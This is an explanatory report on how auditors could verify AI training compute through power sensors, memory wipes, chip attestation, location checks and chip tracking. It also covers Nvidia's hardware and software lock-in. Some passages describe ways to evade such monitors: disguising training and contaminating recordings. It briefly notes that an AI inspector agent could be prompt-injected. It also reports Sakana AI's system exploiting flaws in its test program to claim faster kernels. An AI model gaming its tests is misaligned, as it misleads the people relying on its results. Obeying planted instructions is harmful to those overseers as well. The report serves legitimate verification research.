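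The four disguises in this experiment also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a hidden run needs more than three times as many chip-hours, so one that would otherwise just fit into the 3% remainder would take up about 10%. An imperfect classifier can therefore still help an auditor who also counts chip-hours, because a developer has to use more of them to fool it.

### Checking against recordings of declared work

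An auditor can also record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, which doesn't require examples of every way to disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach, which is close to option C, using a current probe on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor was built only from recordings of inference and idle time. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

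On 100,000 chips, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. A verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

The method also depends on the auditor's recordings containing only permitted work. If the operator runs some training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept it. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting training that shared the chip with inference. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so the auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The recordings therefore need as much supervision as the monitoring.

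A language model could also interpret the readings. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an inspector agent that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. The agent used a record of power, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature to assess whether the chip was training or serving a model and to estimate the model's size. It also gave its confidence and the signals behind its verdict, which would help a human inspector challenge it. The paper gives no accuracy figure, so the agent can't be compared with the classifiers. An inspector agent that also read files or outputs from the developer would be open to prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in the material to change its verdict.

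### Would this work on other accelerators?

These classifier experiments used only Nvidia accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was more than 99% accurate on one chip model after training on the other eight. It did much worse after training on just one model, and classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often got fewer than half of the cases right on data-centre chips. An auditor with only Nvidia readings to train on should therefore not expect reliable results on a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend, whose counters may also measure different things.

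Outside sensors could well work on other chips, because a current probe needs no help from the chip's maker and training on those chips also requires a backward pass and parameter updates. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the sensors do work there. Kimpson's approach may be easier to extend because the auditor makes the recordings on the operator's own chips and doesn't need a classifier that works across models. It would still need a new test on each type of accelerator, and new recordings whenever the declared work changed.

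Scher and Thiergart propose limiting what chips can do instead of trying to detect what they are doing. Chips training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a chip generating text for users sends out very little. A treaty could allow groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would work with any maker's chips, but inspectors would have to guard the cabling, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

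### Proving that a machine holds nothing undeclared

During a long hidden training run, the developer has to store the partly trained model somewhere. If the auditor could make the developer erase everything on the cluster at regular intervals and reload only declared data, the developer would have to restart the hidden run after each erasure or smuggle the model out beforehand.

A memory challenge can show that the erasure took place. The auditor makes the machine fill all its memory with specified random-looking numbers, then requests the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine returns the correct numbers quickly enough, it must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else.

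The deadline stops a cheat from computing the answers on demand. In the version from Amodo Design, an engineering company, the auditor sends a short starting value and the machine calculates the rest, with each number depending on earlier ones. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the company's first test and assumes a one-millisecond deadline. The server's processor can do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in that time, but recomputing a missing number takes at least 65,536.

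Amodo carried out the full procedure only on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The test filled more than 1,900 of the machine's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. Amodo also timed the calculations on a server with H200 chips, and estimates from those measurements that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them.

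A weekly 43-minute wipe would take up about 0.4% of a cluster's time, while a weekly 24-hour wipe would take up 14%. Frequent wipes are therefore practical only if the disks are faster or sit outside the compute trays, where the auditor can check them separately. All the machines also have to be full at the same moment, because otherwise the developer could move a hidden model from one machine to another.

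Amodo hopes to reduce the memory it can't wipe, which mostly holds the operating system and drivers, to less than one gigabyte per machine. Across ten thousand machines, one gigabyte each would still add up to ten terabytes, enough to hold several copies of a trillion-parameter model, so the auditor would have to check what that memory contains. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

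Even a perfect wipe shows only what a machine holds at that moment, not what it computed earlier, so the auditor still needs the accounts for the time between wipes.

### Chips missing from the list

Wipes, sensors and accounts don't help with chips the auditor doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster, excludes undeclared hardware from its scope. At 40% utilisation, 3,200 undeclared chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 800 could do it in a year.

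An auditor can start a list of chips from the developer's own inventory. NVIDIA offers a fleet-management service that catalogues a customer's chips and collects their readings, but it covers only servers on which the operator has installed the software. To find the rest, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips, while a developer can spread a training run over many buildings. Inspectors would compare sales and production records with the chips they count in each data centre, then use cameras to check that none leave. They would also need records of resold and scrapped chips, and the list would be incomplete if chips were smuggled.

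Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines its own inspections with records of nuclear material, remote cameras and satellite images.

Even if rented chips are on the list, the auditor may not know who is using them. A developer could rent from several cloud companies under different names, keeping each contract below the size that attracts attention. To detect this, cloud companies would have to identify the real customer, including the owners behind a shell company, and a regulator would have to add up each customer's contracts. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), these companies could probably recognise large-scale training and inference on their own machines, but couldn't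 verify the details without looking at customers' code or data. Customer identification is less useful when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, or when both answer to a government that wants to hide the run.

Researchers also map large clusters using company announcements, building permits and satellite images. These maps are best at finding very large sites. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 120 megawatts and need conspicuous electrical and cooling equipment. The 3,200 chips needed for a run at the EU threshold would draw about 4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Satellite and energy evidence is therefore much better at ruling out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP than one of 10^25.

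A treaty could make this evidence easier to collect. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, several US–Soviet arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of surveillance. All ten such clauses in its dataset come from two-party agreements, so including one in a treaty among many countries would be new.

### Whistleblowers and the other layers

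Whistleblowers can reveal what sensors miss. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and a secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and electricians. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier set up a secure office near the developer's own and that the developer regularly send staff there. Because many employees would visit, their employer couldn't tell which ones had reported something. Rewards could also encourage people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to.

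Whistleblowing is one of six verification layers in Baker and colleagues' framework. In principle, each layer could check both that declared work matches the developer's description and that there is no undeclared work.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own protected records of its work | The chip's designer or manufacturer may be untrustworthy |
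| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running samples | Unsolved technical problems in interpreting the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who volunteer information | A small or loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Questions that expose inconsistencies between staff | Some people lie well |
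| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Using several layers of checks makes it less likely that a single failure will hide a violation, but only if the auditor combines their results. A developer could leave 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster's work unexplained and run another 2,000 chips at a secret site. Each would account for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, which is below the EU threshold, but their total would exceed it. The auditor therefore needs a single limit for all unexplained computing, including an estimate of how many chips the search may have missed.

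## What can the chip itself report, and who vouches for it?

An accelerator's readings normally pass through the developer's own computers, where the developer could change them. Attestation prevents this for some of the information. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity and software, and the auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. For those facts, the auditor relies on the chip maker, usually Nvidia, instead of the developer.

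### How Nvidia's attestation works

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which lets a customer use rented hardware while preventing its owner from reading or altering the work. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for its accelerators with the H100 generation but left many details unpublished. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works from patents, open driver code and experiments on an H100.

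The process relies on hashes and certificates. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device. The verifier must take something on trust at each step.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The factory burns a unique secret key into the chip | Nobody at Nvidia or the factory kept a copy |
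| Start-up | The chip runs firmware, its built-in control software, only if it carries a valid signature | Nvidia signs only firmware that has no hidden functions |
| Measurement | The chip hashes its firmware and settings, then derives a signing key from its secret key and some of the hashes | The chip's undisclosed circuits measure everything that matters |
| Report | The chip signs a list of 64 measurements | The chip can't sign a false list |
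| Certificates | The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any are no longer valid | Nvidia certifies only genuine chips and cancels certificates when keys leak |
| Comparison | The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values | The reference values belong to sound firmware |

An auditor can make the final comparison against reference values without Nvidia's help, although the values themselves come from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes both a cloud service that returns a signed result and a program that customers can run themselves. Intel operates a separate verification service, but its design still relies on Nvidia's service to check the accelerator. Some Nvidia systems also include an extra security chip that helps them start safely. A regulator can't simply substitute its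 own attestation certificates on that chip, because Nvidia doesn't support anyone else's.

Nvidia's system also depends on a second supplier, because it works only alongside a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which has its own keys and produces its own signed measurements. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine can also undermine the accelerator's protection.

### What a valid report leaves out

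A valid report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running the expected firmware and driver, but not what the chip is computing. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what an attestation result covers, such as whether certificates are valid and whether firmware measurements are available. A chip could produce the same valid report while training a model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing.

The processor's report includes a hash of the software loaded when the virtual machine started. If a developer gave the auditor a copy of the training program, the auditor could check that its hash matches the one in the report. A match would show that the declared program was loaded, but not what data it processed or how long it ran. The program would have to record those things itself.

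Large training runs also need attestation to work across many chips. Gu and colleagues could test only one accelerator at a time because their system didn't support more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer version that encrypts the traffic between several accelerators. The encryption protects the developer's model, but it would also stop an inspector from reading the traffic through a network tap unless the developer shared the keys.

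Gu and colleagues found gaps in the H100's protection and reported them to Nvidia. The system encrypted the contents of commands to the chip's control processor but not all the accompanying information, so an attacker who controlled the host computer might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. The researchers could not determine whether the main path for CUDA programs was secure, because that software is closed-source.

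The design also doesn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. It protects a customer from a data centre's owner, whereas an auditor has to guard against the developer, who may own the data centre and have years of private access to the chips.

### Usage counters

Nvidia's fleet-management service, Fleet Intelligence, sends usage readings from each server to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the service also runs an attestation check daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and the GH200s that trained Apertus, it collects readings without attestation.

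NVIDIA says the chip signs the integrity measurements, while the usage readings come through software that the operator installs. That software is open source, so an auditor can examine it, but the operator can also modify it. A passed integrity check therefore doesn't prove that the usage readings are accurate.

The readings would still be useful to a regulator, because Nvidia would hold a dated record outside the developer's control. To falsify it, a developer would have to start when the run began, probably on thousands of servers, which is much harder than changing one number in a declaration a year later.

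### Other makers' chips

An auditor can't assume that another company's accelerator will produce an equivalent report. AMD and Intel have long offered confidential computing on their ordinary processors, and Nvidia depends on it, but their own accelerators don't necessarily have the same functions. In 2025 Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. This would protect the data but wouldn't record how the chips used it.

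Switching to another maker's chips would also change who vouches for the evidence. If a Google TPU reported on a Google model and signed the report with a key Google had certified, the audited company would be vouching for itself. Amazon would be more independent when vouching for a customer that rents its Trainium chips, but not when vouching for a model it trains itself. A report from a Huawei Ascend chip would depend on Huawei, and a US inspector would have as much reason to doubt Huawei as a Chinese inspector has to doubt Nvidia.

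### Chips that record their own training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips log evidence of what they train. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip and save a copy of the model weights held in its memory to the developer's storage. It would also hash the copy, then either keep the hash in protected memory on the chip or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made.

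The developer would keep the full training record and later have to show that it explains each snapshot. Inspectors would also check the serial numbers and logs of a random sample of chips and look for signs of tampering.

The sample can be quite small. Suppose that the legal limit is 10^25 FLOP and that a developer with 100,000 H100s performs another 10^25 FLOP beyond it in 30 days. Even at full speed, this would occupy about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and the chance that *n* inspections all miss it is:

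(1 − 0.036)^*n*

Inspectors would need to check about 63 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. At real utilisation rates, the developer would need more chips, which would make the run easier to catch. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021.

The chip maker would have to sign only firmware that does the logging and stop chips from going back to older versions that don't. Nvidia set a precedent for restricting chips through firmware when it limited cryptocurrency mining on its own. Shavit acknowledges that a chip maker could collude with a developer to build in a way to switch the logging off, which would be most worrying if a powerful state were under inspection.

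Two years later, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed moving the monitoring from the accelerator to a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This chip would sit between the accelerator and the rest of the system and have access to all the data and instructions passing through. Both chips would be sealed in an enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tampers with it, and could also disable the accelerator permanently.

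Guarantee processors could also combine signed records from many devices to confirm, for example, that a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. This would answer a regulator's question much more directly than Nvidia's current attestation does. The processors could also enforce rules, such as by halting an unlicensed run, if those in charge of the system chose.

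Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every government can examine it. They think some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The products released since then do less. Nvidia has extended confidential computing to groups of accelerators and made Fleet Intelligence generally available, but neither produces Shavit's weight snapshots or a signed total of training compute. Governments and chip makers have put more effort into checking where chips are.

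### Checking where a chip is

Location checks use the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a landmark in Singapore would rule out a data centre on the Chinese mainland.

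A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The operator can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so the easiest way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the landmark, which can then answer for a chip in another country.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* identified methods based on delay as the most promising approach. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia chips should need only a firmware update to support them, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method can't reliably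 distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is renting a chip.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences between them, to avoid depending on stored keys. The method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a verifier would need it to work on hundreds of thousands.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as an option for customers. PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips. Those companies will use it to show the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, which chips they have and where.

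The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large cluster. Nvidia did not announce a start date, the chip models affected or what would happen to companies that refuse.

Congress may soon require location checks. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on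 his account.

By 9 December 2026, the House had included the bill in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The Chip Security Act might not require chips to report anything themselves. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* would have accepted on-site audits or certificates from US companies instead of signals from the chip. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August applied to chips before they were exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the final law has the same scope, it will help auditors list chips abroad but do little about chips that never leave the US.

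### Why a rival state would object

Academic researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to the hardware. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find. The proposal therefore includes inspections as well as signatures.

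Inspections are less useful against changes made before the chip leaves the factory. A manufacturer could change the electrical properties of a few transistors without altering the visible layout, or add a small circuit among billions of others. Inspectors would find no broken seal or scratched package, and might have no trustworthy original for comparison. An open-source guarantee processor would let both sides study the design, but they would still need to know that the factory had followed it.

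China has already raised such doubts about Nvidia. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which said US experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Days later, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the US was considering software or physical changes to make chips easier to track.

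Nvidia denies that its chips have hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that denial, because the operator installs the software and it can't change the chip's settings. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill. But China can't confirm Nvidia's denial while so much of the firmware and hardware design remains secret. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that chip-level controls could weaken foreign confidence in US products if Washington introduces them too early.

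Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s: how to build a device that can measure a nuclear warhead and confirm that it is real without revealing its design. The country that owns the warhead worries that the device will leak secrets, while the inspecting country worries that the owner has rigged it. Researchers still have no complex device that both sides trust. An AI accelerator is far more complicated than most of the instruments they considered, which is one reason some researchers would rather build verification systems that don't depend on trusted chips.

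### Why a domestic regulator can accept more

A domestic regulator only needs cheating to be difficult and risky enough to deter a company, so the chip doesn't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Faking attestation for one chip might require only one stolen key, but a training run at the EU threshold would occupy about 3,200 chips for 90 days. Unless the developer found a flaw that worked on all of them, it would have to compromise thousands of chips without any of the staff involved reporting it. The regulator could also compare the chips' records with electricity bills and seize suspicious hardware for testing.

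This argument holds only if the vendor has no reason to help the developer cheat. Nvidia profits from selling chips, and in December 2026 US senators questioned its chief executive about the diversion of its products to China. A regulator could reduce the risk by making false attestations a crime, requiring Nvidia to keep records of what it signs, and having independent engineers examine the firmware. The US government could impose these duties on Nvidia directly, while European regulators would probably need American cooperation to examine how the company makes its chips and protects its keys.

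## What keeps AI developers on Nvidia's hardware and software?

A regulator who doesn't want to rely on Nvidia's signatures needs chips, or at least software, from other companies. Most AI developers have stayed with Nvidia, for reasons that also determine how hard it would be for an auditor to check their work on other chips or software.

### How large is Nvidia's share?

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which puts it at over 60%. The underlying dataset, *AI Chip Sales*, covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Epoch estimates their sales from financial reports, company statements and media coverage, then converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing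 its listed peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. Where Epoch gives a range, the top is usually about twice the bottom. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips.

Nvidia's share depends heavily on what one counts. The first two rows below come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the third from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the last from *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), in which the investment firm AdValorem summarizes figures from the market researcher IDC.

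| Measure | Period | Nvidia | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use | Up to late 2025 | Over 66% | Google |
| Chips sold | Up to late 2025 | About half | Google |
| Computing power shipped | Last quarter of 2025 | 65.5% | Google, about 22% |
| Chips shipped to China | First half of 2026 | 34% | Huawei, 28% |

Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips, but doesn't say what they measure. Nvidia's share of spending would be higher than its share of computing power, because it charges much more for the same speed. In its dataset, Epoch prices an H100 at about $25,000 and estimates that Google pays its suppliers about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has 93% of the H100's 8-bit speed. If the two companies supplied equal amounts of computing power at those prices, Nvidia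 would account for about 85% of the spending.

The 2025 figures are also becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice what Google shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The effect on Nvidia's share depends on how much Nvidia's shipments have grown since then.

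### Moving one attention kernel

Koh describes a company that builds its products on CUDA as having its entire codebase tied to Nvidia, but some code is tied more closely than other code. A researcher who writes a model in PyTorch may never write any CUDA, and the same Python can in principle run on any chip that PyTorch supports. The dependence on Nvidia is in the lower-level kernels that PyTorch calls to run the model.

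For common operations, PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, and cuDNN supplies other standard parts of neural networks. Both are closed-source, so a rival has to write its own versions and spend years tuning them. Nvidia does publish the source code of a third library, NCCL, which moves data between chips, and AMD has adapted it for its own accelerators.

Developers also write custom kernels that have no ready-made equivalent for other chips. A well-known example is FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo released for Nvidia chips in 2022. It speeds up attention, which scores how relevant each token is to the others and averages information from the tokens using weights based on those scores.

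For a text of 8,192 tokens, a simple program calculates 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and repeats this many times in every layer. Moving all those scores to the chip's main memory and back can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes them in small blocks that stay in fast memory next to the arithmetic units. For each token, it keeps the largest score so far (*m*), a running total (*t*) and a running output (*o*). When it reaches a new block with scores *s* and token values *v*, it updates them:

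*m*′ = the larger of *m* and the highest *s* in the block

*t*′ = *t* × e^(*m* − *m*′) + the sum of e^(*s* − *m*′)

*o*′ = *o* × e^(*m* − *m*′) + the sum of e^(*s* − *m*′) × *v*

After the last block, it divides *o* by *t*. These formulas work on any chip, but an engineer moving a version tuned for the H100 to AMD's MI300X has to change almost everything around them.

| Part of the kernel | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
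|---|---|---|
| Formulas | As above | The same |
| Block size | Must fit in 228 kilobytes of fast memory | Must fit in 64 kilobytes |
| Threads (parallel strands of the program) | Run in groups of 32 | Run in groups of 64 |
| Matrix instructions | Work on large blocks in the background | Different instructions, with smaller blocks |
| Loading data | A dedicated copying unit can do it | The threads do it themselves |

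A Google TPU has no such groups of threads, so the engineer would have to write a new program in a different language. Training also needs a second kernel for the backward pass, so the engineer does all this twice, then tests both kernels and tunes them for speed. Changing the block size also changes the order of additions, so a verifier who wants a bit-exact replay would need to preserve details that an ordinary port can change.

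Moving to a newer Nvidia chip can require rewriting software too. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the previous version of FlashAttention reached only 35% of an H100's peak speed, while the new version, which used features specific to that chip generation, reached up to 75%. The team, which included Nvidia engineers, published the code, so Nvidia's customers got the improvement without rewriting the software themselves.

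New methods often appear on CUDA first because researchers write for the chips that they and their readers have. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips AI papers mention. It projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions this year, or 44,715, compared with 472 for AMD and 213 for Huawei's Ascend 910. The count suggests which chips a published method is most likely to run on without changes, but it is a poor guide to what large companies use privately. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7%, even though Google relies on them for its own models.

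### Licence terms on translation

Since 2021, Nvidia's online licence for its CUDA software has barred users from avoiding this work by decompiling or disassembling programs built with CUDA to translate them for another maker's chips. Decompiling turns a finished program back into code a person can read and change.

The restriction applies to compiled programs, so it doesn't stop developers from translating source code they wrote themselves. AMD offers a free tool that does much of this automatically. The legal risk falls mainly on translation layers, which convert a compiled CUDA program's instructions as it runs. AMD funded one called ZLUDA for two years. In 2024, its developer took the code down at AMD's request and started again from an older version.

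An auditor who receives the developer's source code can translate most of it without raising the licence problem. But Nvidia supplies the closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN only as compiled programs. Running them through a translation layer on an AMD chip might be a convenient way to copy their exact behaviour, but it would raise the licence problem. EU law allows some decompiling to make programs work together, even if a contract forbids it, but it is unclear whether this covers an audit. A regulator would therefore do better to get explicit permission from Nvidia or through legislation.

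### Links, tools and supply

Nvidia's chips also work best with each other. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so developers divide it among several, which exchange results many times a second. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, joins 72 of them in one of its current racks. Developers decide how to divide a model partly by how many chips share a fast connection, so moving to a system with smaller groups or slower links can mean reorganising the whole training program. They also can't add a few AMD chips to an NVLink rack to try them out. Since 2025, Nvidia has offered to license NVLink to some other chip designers, which could make mixed systems easier to build, but those systems would still depend on Nvidia's technology.

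Engineers' skills and tools also keep developers on Nvidia, though their effect is harder to measure. Nvidia supplies programs that find memory errors in a kernel or show which instruction is slowing it down, and many engineers have used them since university. An engineer on a newer stack may spend days working out whether a fault is in their own code, the compiler or the chip. Koh attributes part of Nvidia's position to the many users who already know its tools.

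A developer whose software runs on other hardware still needs a supplier with chips to sell. According to Epoch AI's overview, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and TSMC packages the memory and processor together. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production. A company that orders enough memory and packaging years in advance can deliver when its competitors can't, and Nvidia is the largest buyer. This advantage has limits, though. Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter, which it could hardly have done if Nvidia had reserved all the memory and packaging.

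### How well does code move in practice?

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested portability in *The Grand Illusion* by running functions from three popular frameworks on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely, and 81% ran more than ten times slower than on a GPU. On GPUs, 22% of the functions from TensorFlow, a Google framework, failed at least partly.

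These 2023 results are dated, and they may exaggerate the slowdown for whole models. A TPU's compiler works best when it can optimise an entire program, but the test timed functions one by one. PyTorch support has also improved. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google introduced TorchTPU, open-source software for running PyTorch programs on TPUs with minimal changes, and that Amazon has announced a counterpart for its Trainium chips. ServerNews cautions that programs that run on these chips won't necessarily run as fast as on Nvidia's, because engineers have optimised PyTorch for CUDA. Repeating the test with the new software would show how much of the gap remains.

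In *CASS*, Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate Nvidia kernels for AMD chips. The models translated 95% of source code correctly but only 37.5% of assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. This gives auditors another reason to insist on source code.

### Can AI do the rewriting?

Writing kernels is a good task for AI because a program can check the result, by comparing the kernel's output with that of a slow but reliable version and timing both. If models can write good kernels for any chip, the years of work that went into Nvidia's libraries become less of an obstacle to everyone else.

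In *KernelBench*, an early test, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models 250 tasks, and even the best models wrote a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) extended the test to Huawei and Google chips and found that models did worse on platforms for which they had seen less code in training. On that evidence, AI might have widened Nvidia's lead at first, because models have far more CUDA code to learn from.

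Google DeepMind had more success in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many versions of a program and keeps improving the best. It sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini models on TPUs by 23%, and a version of FlashAttention for GPUs by up to 32.5%. Language models have improved greatly since those tests, so the 2025 scores probably understate how much of a port today's models could do.

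Checking AI-written kernels is still a problem. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, then acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the testing program. A faulty kernel may waste a developer's training run, or may lead an auditor to accuse an honest developer of lying, so auditors would need to test a kernel against a second implementation before relying on it.

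### The largest developers are already spreading out

Lock-in hasn't stopped the companies with the most computing power from using other chips. Epoch AI found that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, and Anthropic and Google later confirmed this.

Air Street Press also adds up the contracts that disclose their size in gigawatts of electrical power. By July 2026, OpenAI had contracts for 26 gigawatts, of which 10 were for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD and 10 for custom chips developed with Broadcom. Anthropic's disclosed contracts came to 6 gigawatts, of which 1 was for Nvidia systems. This total excludes part of Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon, so Nvidia's share of its plans is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

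A contract for chips can be signed long before a cluster is running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* still describes OpenAI as predominantly using Nvidia chips, and Broadcom has only recently started to ship chips of OpenAI's own design, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. In June, Chen's (2026) *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference, where rivals had hoped to do better.

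Smaller customers have also started to consider other suppliers. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and others were winning converts even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. In China, export controls have forced many buyers to choose alternatives. Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre and is developing programming tools with Huawei. But *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia remained ahead in training the most advanced models, the work that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

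### Competition cases

Competition authorities could weaken some of these ties, for example by making Nvidia change its licence terms or publish more about how its software works. None of the main cases had produced such a remedy by December 2026.

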